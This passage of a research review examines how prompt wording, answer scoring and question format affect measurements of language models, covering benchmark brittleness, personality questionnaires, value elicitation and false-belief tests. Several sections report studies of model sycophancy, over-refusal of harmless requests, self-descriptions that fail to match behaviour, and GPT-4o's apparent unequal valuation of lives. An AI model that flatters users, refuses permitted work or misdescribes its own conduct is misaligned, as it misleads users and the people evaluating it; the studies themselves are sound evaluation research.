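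Paraphrasing the instruction also changed which model scored highest. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first out of 11 with one instruction and ninth with another. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every instruction produces the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. Most benchmarks compared models using a single instruction, so replacing one word with a synonym might have changed their conclusions.

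Some of these scores look suspicious, though. Mizrahi and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 which of two words rhymes with a third. It scored 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 8% suggests that the model usually wrote something the scoring script didn't accept, as with the yes/no questions in the step-by-step experiments.

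### Why form matters to a model trained on text

Some sensitivity to form is what we should expect from next-token prediction. Punctuation and capital letters help to distinguish an exam paper from a forum post, and different kinds of text continue in different ways. In an idealised form, the prediction is an average over the possible sources of the text:

p(answer | text) = Σ p(source | text) × p(answer | text, source)

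The best prediction averages over all the sources that the text might have come from, weighted by how likely each one is. Holtzman and Tan imagine training data in which answers to mathematics problems are right 80% of the time when a comma is correctly placed and 40% of the time when it is misplaced. If a prompt left it equally likely that the author was careful or careless, the best prediction would give the right answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. Fixing the comma would raise this to 80%, although the problem would be the same, so a model that behaved like this would be doing mathematics badly even though it was predicting text well.

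Instruction tuning works against this effect, because it trains a model to respond properly to requests in many forms. So it was odd that instruction-tuned models still seemed so fragile.

### Scoring the written answer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that part of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all instruction-tuned. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and three asked for free answers. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which differed in the instruction, the option labels and the way they asked for a reply. The questions stayed the same, and the models always generated the most likely token.

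Hua and colleagues then scored the models in two ways. In the conventional, rigid method, a program took the most probable option as the model's choice on the multiple-choice tests. On two of the three free-answer tests, a program extracted an answer by fixed rules and compared it with the correct one. The third test had no such rules. In the second method, each model wrote its reply, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

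On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy again varied widely with the prompt template under rigid scoring. Gemma-2, one of the open-weight models, scored between 25% and 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the written replies, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. For every pair of templates, Hua and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both templates rank the models identically and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge. Under rigid scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers had completely reversed the ranking.

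The judge might have introduced errors, so Hua and colleagues had human annotators check samples from every benchmark, and the annotators closely agreed with it. On ARC-Challenge, replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini made little difference. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a judge wasn't needed because the conventional program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression. The rank correlation there was 0.96 with either method.

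A likely reason Gemma-2 did so badly under rigid scoring is that instruction-tuned models often begin their replies with something other than the answer. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.97 to starting with "The", as in "The correct answer is C". The four answer letters then share at most the remaining 0.03, and "A" may be more probable than "C". A program that compares only the letters would record "A", even if the model would have gone on to write that the answer is C. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write and are more sensitive to the format of the prompt.

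The method of scoring can even reverse the apparent effect of a change in layout. On the stereotype task, the version with colons did far worse when Sclar and colleagues ranked the probabilities of the options. It did better, with 61.2% against 33.2%, when they checked whether the model's output began with the right answer.

### What stable averages hide

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than people had believed. The evidence is good for average scores on their benchmarks but weaker for individual answers. A model's average can stay the same even when its answers to many of the questions change.

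Human annotations provide a check on this. For each benchmark, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, all 12 times. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder test, the figure for Gemma-2 was only 52%.

Guessing probably explains part of this. If a model made a new random guess among four options each time, only about 3% of questions would get the same verdict 12 times in a row. Gemma-2 was far more consistent than that, but its answers to a large share of the questions still depended on irrelevant details of the prompt. The model rankings on GPQA also remained unstable, with an average correlation of 0.50 for the four open-weight models even with the judge.

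Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two kinds of variation mathematically. Let q be the share of prompt variants with which a model answers a particular question correctly. The total variance in correctness is then

variance of q across questions + average of q(1 − q)

The first term is large if some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large if a model answers the same question correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another. Two models could both score 75% on average. One might always get the same three quarters of the questions right, which would make its second term zero. The other might get every question right with three prompts out of four, which would make its first term zero. Their average scores are the same, but a researcher would have very different reasons to trust a single answer from each.

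How well a phrasing works also usually depends on the example. Sadrieh (2026), in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular combination of phrasing and example, and on some tasks the figure was above 70%.

Flips in answers caused by changes in wording or scoring matter a great deal for claims about cognition. They tend to cancel out in benchmarks, which average over hundreds of questions, but a study that relies on one story or a short personality questionnaire has far fewer answers to average.

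### Results on newer models

Romanou and colleagues also tested more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. They altered the questions of well-known benchmarks in ways that kept the correct answer the same. For each type of change, they recorded how far accuracy fell with the most harmful variant. The averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, include these:

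| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models seem to handle stray quotation marks and blank lines better, but size helps much less with typos. Paraphrases lowered scores only a little, except for GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with almost no reasoning to limit costs. The models had to reply with the letter of an option, so some of the lower scores may again come from replies in the wrong format.

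A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This doesn't require large changes in scores, because models with similar scores can swap places after a small one. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that the prompt accounts for up to half of the variance in some models' correctness. They ran each prompt only once, so for models that sample their replies this figure includes ordinary randomness, and they treat it as an upper bound.

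Typos can lower a model's accuracy even when it reasons step by step. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, solved 42% of 100 GSM8K problems when it answered immediately and 90% when it reasoned step by step. When letters were swapped in some of the words, its accuracy with reasoning fell to 70%.

The small effect of paraphrases is more surprising, because an earlier experiment had found a larger one. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had two models with 7 billion parameters reword science questions for each other, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Hua and colleagues' templates had changed only the instructions around a question, so the models may have memorised the original questions and done worse on reworded ones. But Navarro Carranza found that the paraphrases sometimes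 added or left out information. When Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to write their paraphrases, even the small open-weight models lost little more than a point at most. Poor paraphrases therefore seem to explain much of the larger drop, although Romanou and colleagues warn that a model's rewording may make a question easier to read.

Questions without a right answer need the same check. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes an experiment in which models choose what to protect first. In one case, rain is falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. The researchers had another model reword the prompts and compared the choices on 262 matched pairs. The choices were robust to these rewordings, though other rewordings might still change them.

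### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

Having a judge read the written answer solves one problem but assumes that the answer is a good guide to what the model has learned. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) challenged this assumption for knowledge of language. Some linguists had asked models whether sentences were grammatical and drawn sweeping conclusions from their poor answers about what models fail to understand.

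A metalinguistic prompt asks a model for a judgement about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. To answer correctly, the model has to distinguish good sentences from bad ones and also report the difference when asked. Measuring probabilities directly avoids the need for a report. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys". The researcher compares the two probabilities without asking the model about grammar.

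Hu and Levy compared the two methods on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the more plausible ending, for example "The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview";
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

For the last pair, the direct method is to check whether the model gives the first sentence a higher probability. The metalinguistic method is to show the model both sentences, ask which is better, and compare the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". Hu and Levy presented the sentences in both orders, so that a preference for "1" couldn't improve a model's score, and worded the question in three ways. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models, the latest being text-davinci-003.

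The direct method nearly always did at least as well as the metalinguistic prompts. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word. Even when Hu and Levy asked a model which word was most likely to come next, its answer didn't always match its own prediction. The models did better at comparing two sentences than at judging one by itself, so part of the difficulty came from the type of question.

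Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, connected this to research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would lower the scores of less capable models the most, as they do with younger children.

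The researchers tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In two of the four tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and judging grammar, they compared metalinguistic prompts with direct measurement. In the other two, they compared having the model write its own answer with a forced choice, where they only checked which of several given answers had the highest probability. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to work out the price of the coat. The intuitive answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

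For tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods in log odds, which are ln(a/(1 − a)) for a model with accuracy a. A model that scored 90% on the less demanding version and 70% on the more demanding one would have a gap of 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35. As they had predicted, the gap tended to shrink as models got bigger. The trend was statistically significant for three of the four tasks, though only just for grammar. They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during training, and the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier.

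The chair-and-coat puzzles were the exception, and they show a weakness of forced choice. The small models were slightly more likely to give the correct answer than the intuitive one, but much more likely to give other, atypical answers than either. A forced choice between $1.50 and $3 counts this as a success, even though the models would hardly ever give the correct answer on their own. An undemanding test can therefore overstate a model's ability as well as reveal a hidden one.

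Current models still show large gaps between choosing an answer and producing one. On *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions, some models score above 94% on multiple choice and below 25% when they have to complete a text. Here the more demanding format may be measuring a real difference in ability, because someone can recognise a painter's name without being able to recall it.

### Which probability?

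Hu and Levy recommend probability scoring and Hua and colleagues blame it for misleading results, but the two positions are compatible because they concern the probabilities of different pieces of text. Hu and Levy's direct method uses the probability of the sentence under study. Hua and colleagues criticise using the probability of an answer option after a question. That measurement still requires the model to interpret the question and relate it to the options, and it assumes that the reply will start the way the researcher expects.

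The effect of the scoring method also depends on the type of model. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), ranking the options used to be sensible because base models such as GPT-3 were poor at following instructions, and their free continuations were often impossible to interpret as answers. The results of Sclar and colleagues, who worked mostly with base models, fit this explanation. The median gap between layouts was 7.5 points when they ranked the options, but between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, when they required an exact match. Under exact matching, the models often lost points because they had not given any of the valid answers. Ranking the options avoids this problem, but it can penalise a chat model for answering in its own words.

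Hu and Levy scored their metalinguistic prompts by the probabilities of replies such as "1" and "Yes", a kind of measurement that later proved unreliable for chat models. Part of the disadvantage of asking might disappear if researchers used a modern chat model and read the whole reply. This is less of a worry for Flan-T5, because developers trained models of that type to give short answers in fixed formats. Hu and Levy couldn't test ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't make its chat models' probabilities available.

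Measuring a model's probabilities directly also has problems of validity. A sentence can have a low probability because it is ungrammatical or because it is about something unusual. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) points out that this makes it unclear whether a difference in probability reflects grammar or mere likelihood. Comparing minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single feature, removes much of this ambiguity but perhaps not all.

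For some abilities, it isn't obvious which probabilities to compare. If someone says that some of the guests have left, we usually infer that not all of them have. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences of this type, and nearly all the models were less accurate when their probabilities were measured directly than when they were given metalinguistic prompts. The rule that probabilities reveal more than answers works best for abilities close to predicting text, such as grammar.

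### What a failure shows

Hu and Levy's main conclusion is that a bad answer to a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge in question. They suggest that a model's competence in language lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and that its answers to prompts are performance.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. People can correct their slips given more time, whereas a model computes the same distribution however long one waits, so Katzir takes its errors to reflect its competence. But Hu and Levy note that examples in the prompt or room to reason can correct a model's errors, as step-by-step reasoning did in the arithmetic experiments.

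How much a failure proves depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a model assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to an ungrammatical version, but picks the wrong sentence when asked which is grammatical. The probabilities refute the claim that nothing in the model distinguishes the two sentences. The wrong answer supports the claim that the model can't judge grammar on request, which is the claim that matters to someone who wants to use it as a proofreader.

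To test whether a model really lacks an ability, a researcher can add a control task with the same demands. For example, the model could see the same two sentences and answer "1" or "2" to indicate which contains the word "has". If it succeeds but still can't pick the grammatical sentence, the question's format is a much less plausible explanation for the failure. That explanation is also less plausible for large models than for small ones if the trend that Hu and Frank found continues beyond 70 billion parameters.

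### Is brittleness useful data?

Holtzman and Tan argue that prompts are brittle because models infer a lot from very little context. This sensitivity to wording makes prompt engineering harder, but they say it makes prompt science "significantly more potent", because researchers can learn from each unexpected change in the output which features of a text influence a model.

This is true of some changes. When McCoy and colleagues changed the shift of a cipher, the pattern of failures suggested that performance depended on how often each cipher appeared in the training text. But when a change comes from the scoring, as with Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, researchers mainly learn about their scoring program.

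The changes that remain don't fit very well with Holtzman and Tan's explanation that models are sensitive because they lack context. If that were the reason, giving a model more solved examples should help, because they make the task much clearer. When Sclar and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70B one example, a quarter of the tasks had a gap of at least 29 points between the best and the worst layout, and this rose to at least 31 points when they gave it five.

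When one prompt layout beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. We would expect more agreement, since models trained on similar text should learn similar things from punctuation. The word "lacks" also had opposite effects on two sizes of Flan-T5. These regularities are real, but they apply to particular models and have so far produced few general findings.

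Typos are a more promising case, because they harmed every model that Romanou and colleagues tested. Under Holtzman and Tan's theory, this would happen because the model infers a careless author and predicts a careless answer. A simpler explanation is that a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which makes the question harder to process. Researchers could test between these explanations by putting the typos in an irrelevant opening sentence and leaving the question intact. If accuracy were lower than with the same sentence spelled correctly, that would favour Holtzman and Tan's theory.

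## Do questionnaires measure a model's personality and values?

Most of the tests in the last section had right answers, which helped researchers work out how much of a model's apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. A personality questionnaire has no answer key, so if a model agrees that it "is talkative" under one prompt and disagrees under another, researchers can't look up which answer is correct.

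Researchers have given models many of these questionnaires anyway. The most popular ones measure the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) by asking people how strongly they agree with statements about themselves, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, more advanced models usually score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but the same model may show different traits when the topic or the system instructions change.

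Calling a model agreeable makes a capacity claim, here meaning a claim about a general tendency. If the claim is true, the model should behave agreeably in many situations, including ones that look nothing like a questionnaire.

### The prompt also describes the test-taker

A person filling in a questionnaire is separate from the questionnaire. But researchers often ask a model to answer as a particular character, and the prompt then contains both the questions and the description of that character. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth* that the prompt is the measuring instrument and also, together with the model's weights, the respondent. Changing the instructions may therefore change the character too.

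Schwager and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt matters. They took five personas from a public dataset, such as Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga and puts off her financial reviews. They then prepared five versions of each of four other parts, which were supposed to mean the same thing:

- the wording of the persona;
- the task instruction, adapted from published studies;
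- the questionnaire item, for example "Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say";
- the symbols for the answer options (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5).

The combinations make 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for each item. The researchers ran them on 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. For every prompt, they recorded the probability of each of the five options.

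They compared these sets of probabilities using the 1-Wasserstein distance. The probabilities are like piles of sand on five steps, and the distance is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If one prompt makes a model certain to answer "agree" and another makes it certain to answer "strongly agree", the distance is 1. If only half of the probability moves up a step, the distance is 0.5, and if all of it moves from one end of the scale to the other, the distance is 4.

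With the persona held fixed, prompts meant to be equivalent produced Big Five answers that differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. For most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols (such as numbers or letters) shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did.

### How much of the variation comes from the persona?

Shifts of this size might be tolerable if switching to a different persona moved the answers much further. To check, Schwager and colleagues calculated what share of the total variation in answers each part of the prompt explains. They then combined the shares into the artefact share of explained variation:

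ASV = (sum of artefact shares) / (sum of artefact shares + persona share)

As an invented example, suppose the task instruction explains 0.08 of the variation, the option symbols 0.10, the item wording 0.02 and the persona wording 0.05, while the choice of persona explains 0.20. The ASV is then 0.25/0.45, or about 56%, so changes that shouldn't matter explain more than the choice of persona does. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.55 of the variation, which comes from combinations of parts, such as an instruction that only has an effect when the options are labelled with letters.

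Most items had an ASV above 50% in most of the models. The persona explained almost nothing in the smallest models and more in the larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters some Big Five items had an ASV above 50%. The Short Dark Triad did worse, with a median ASV between 80% and 100% in most models.

A high ASV can also arise when the personas hardly differ on the trait, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the questionnaire is useless. Antonia's description contains nothing about whether she manipulates people. If the other four descriptions are equally uninformative, the persona share will be close to zero, and even small artefacts will produce an ASV near 100%. Schwager and colleagues accept that their personas may have too little detail. But this can't explain why a single persona's answers moved by half a step or more.

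Some of the variants aren't quite equivalent either. One rewording of the Antonia persona leaves out her age and her camera, and replaces her habit of putting off financial reviews with financial struggles, so it arguably describes a different person. This probably doesn't matter much, because persona wording had one of the smallest effects.

The researchers also read the answers from token probabilities, which can misrepresent what a chat model would write. This can't fully explain why the answers moved. Qwen3-8B's Big Five answers moved by 0.63 steps on average, even though it put 99.9% of its probability on the answer options and so would almost always have written one of them.

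The experiment supports the regularity claim that small models' questionnaire answers depend heavily on the form of the prompt when the models answer without reasoning. We can't tell from it whether the same is true of the largest models. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and people's answers change somewhat with the format of a survey too.

### Answers that fit together

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that models' answers often form the patterns psychologists look for. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), one of the most thorough checks of this, gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 related tests, and assessed the reliability and construct validity of the answers.

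Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, report good results of this kind with a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations. The items cover how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. They collected 500 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, and compared them with answers from 248 people. Answers to items on the same topic correlated in every model except LLaMA-2, which is evidence of convergent validity, and the three topics were distinct in all four models' answers. The answers about usefulness and ease of use explained 44% of the variation in purchase intention for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-3.5, compared with 60% for people.

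Li and colleagues call this last result predictive validity, but the answers predict only other answers in the same survey. GPT-4o doesn't shop at Amazon, so its answers can't be compared with actual shopping behaviour.

Li and colleagues also collected the answers in a way that encouraged consistency. Because the models' answers hardly varied otherwise, the researchers began each run with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the remaining questions one at a time, with all the earlier answers in its prompt. If the first answer was that recommendations are very useful, a model that continues text well will answer the rest like someone who likes recommendations. The correlations therefore show that the model has learned which opinions tend to go together, but they don't show that it holds any of them.

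This capacity is still interesting, and Li and colleagues mostly describe it as psychological reasoning. But the models' results didn't match the human data very closely. Among people, ease of use had about three times as much weight as usefulness in predicting purchase intention (0.65 against 0.22). In all four models, usefulness had more weight than ease of use. Li and colleagues still count this as agreement with the human results, because all the weights were positive and statistically significant.

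### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A better test of a personality score is whether it predicts what a model does outside the questionnaire. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, followed by tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earned points and bad cards lost them.
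- For social bias, it matched words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, which showed whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings agreed.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

Research on people suggests which traits should go with which behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

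Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, which changed how the models described themselves much more than how easily they gave in to a user. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt contained the persona by about 52 (a regression coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). With other wordings of the persona, the coefficient for sycophancy reached 0.32, which is still small.

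There are two reasons not to conclude too much from this. First, Big Five scores don't predict specific behaviour very well in people either, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Second, the results for individual models compare runs of the same model with different system prompts, temperatures and random samples. If a model is about equally agreeable every time, the small differences between runs may be mostly noise.

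Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, tried a more suitable questionnaire in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, about as well as people's intentions predict what they do, but Big Five scores still did not predict it.

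The average of 0.40 leaves out the bias task, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. On that task, models that reported a stronger intention to be fair gave more stereotyped answers (a correlation of −0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues had expected such a mismatch, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

With the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive link overall. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both set-ups, but their sycophantic behaviour changed. So having the questionnaire in the prompt seems to have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Only the results from separate conversations are relevant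 to how a model will behave with users who have never seen the questionnaire.

These studies mostly compare a model with itself. People choosing between models would rather know whether a model that rates itself as more cautious than another really is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with a questionnaire about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. Their answers formed five very reliable scales: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

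The average correlation between the questionnaire and the human ratings was 0.09. People's ratings agreed much better with those of AI judges (0.51), so the models did differ in ways a good questionnaire could detect. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models the uncertainty range includes zero. Models that described themselves as verbose hardly wrote longer replies than the others. The questionnaire measured something stable about how models describe themselves, but those descriptions were poor predictors of how they behave.

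In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behaviour even more closely. They rewrote questionnaire items as statements about giving advice, then turned each one into scenarios in which a user asks what to do. In one scenario, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings. All 25 models' self-ratings fell below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale. But in scenarios that divided human participants, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

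This contrast is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to half of the scenarios. The stronger evidence is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice.

### Does GPT-4o value some lives more than others?

Values might be easier to measure than personality, because researchers can ask a model to choose between outcomes instead of asking it to describe itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and required it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

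They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is, that would reproduce the choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

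Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices between pairs of three outcomes would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models' choices produced one less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

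Consistent choices don't prove that a model has values. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would also be consistent, never picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. But its choices would change if someone translated the options, whereas GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across seven languages and changes in typography, question wording and option labels. This is good evidence that the model's choices depend on what the outcomes are.

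In their most disturbing result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this rate by fitting curves to the model's choices between different numbers of people. On these curves, utility grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. A fairly small gap in utility between two countries can therefore become a tenfold exchange rate.

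Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" in every comparison.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias is largely a product of the format, which seems too strong. Even when forced to choose, a model could show that it has no preference by answering "A" in both orders, which averages out to 50%. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o does this when it has to choose between $3,000 and a car. Khan and colleagues also asked about every pair in both orders, and the differences between countries remained. Something in GPT-4o distinguishes the countries, although it doesn't show up when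 the model can decline to choose.

The neutral answers are hard to interpret too. Developers train chat models to avoid offensive statements, and "No preference" is the safe reply to a question about whose life is worth more, so even a prejudiced person might choose it. Researchers could address this by keeping the neutral option but offering different numbers of lives, say one person in Japan or five in the United States. A model that valued everyone equally should choose the five. If GPT-4o chose the one, the question format would be an unlikely explanation.

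Khan and colleagues have stronger evidence against broad claims about a model's cultural values. They gave five leading models of 2024 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. So a change of format could make a model look closer to one country's opinions than another's. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so the problem isn't limited to small models like those Schwager and colleagues tested.

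Both this result and the stable utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o can be right, because their 500 outcomes differ enormously in how good or bad they are. GPT-4o will rank an asteroid impact below a kayak under almost any wording, so the overall ranking can stay stable even if many close comparisons change. Most choices in opinion surveys are close, as are most comparisons between lives in different countries.

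Mazeika and colleagues say that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their choice data support a strong claim of regularity, that large models rank very different outcomes consistently when they have to choose. Their open-ended questions give some support to a more general tendency. To claim that GPT-4o values Japanese lives more than American ones, researchers would also need to find the same preference in tasks that don't ask about it, such as dividing a limited supply of medicine between hospitals in the two countries.

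## What does passing a false-belief test show?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Unlike a personality questionnaire, a test of theory of mind has right answers. Psychologists have tested children for it since the early 1980s, and researchers have tried many of the same tests on language models. This research is most advanced for the false-belief test. Models passed it, critics altered it until the models failed, and researchers have since traced part of how some models reach their answers.

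### The Sally-Anne task

In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Most children begin to get this right at around age four.

The belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble was, without considering what Sally knew. Researchers usually also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

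A correct answer is good evidence that a child understands beliefs, but a machine might produce it in some other way. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test might still be good for animals.

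Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in models largely because they don't specify whether they mean giving the same answers as people or computing those answers in the same way.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Early in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside it, and she reads the label. Kosinski added an unfinished sentence to the story and measured the probabilities of possible endings. After "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the added text had Sam open the bag and look inside, the model gave "popcorn" 100%. GPT-3.5 therefore answered differently about Sam's belief and about what was in the bag.

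Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the stories. In one version, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is made of transparent plastic, so anyone can see what is inside. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label. GPT-3.5 again predicted, with a probability of 95%, that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

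Another of Kosinski's stories follows the Sally-Anne pattern. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and then John comes home. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a probability of 98% to John thinking that the cat is in the basket. In each of Ullman's versions, the answer that was right for the original story is wrong or has nothing to support it:

| Story | Change | Probability of the original answer |
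|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
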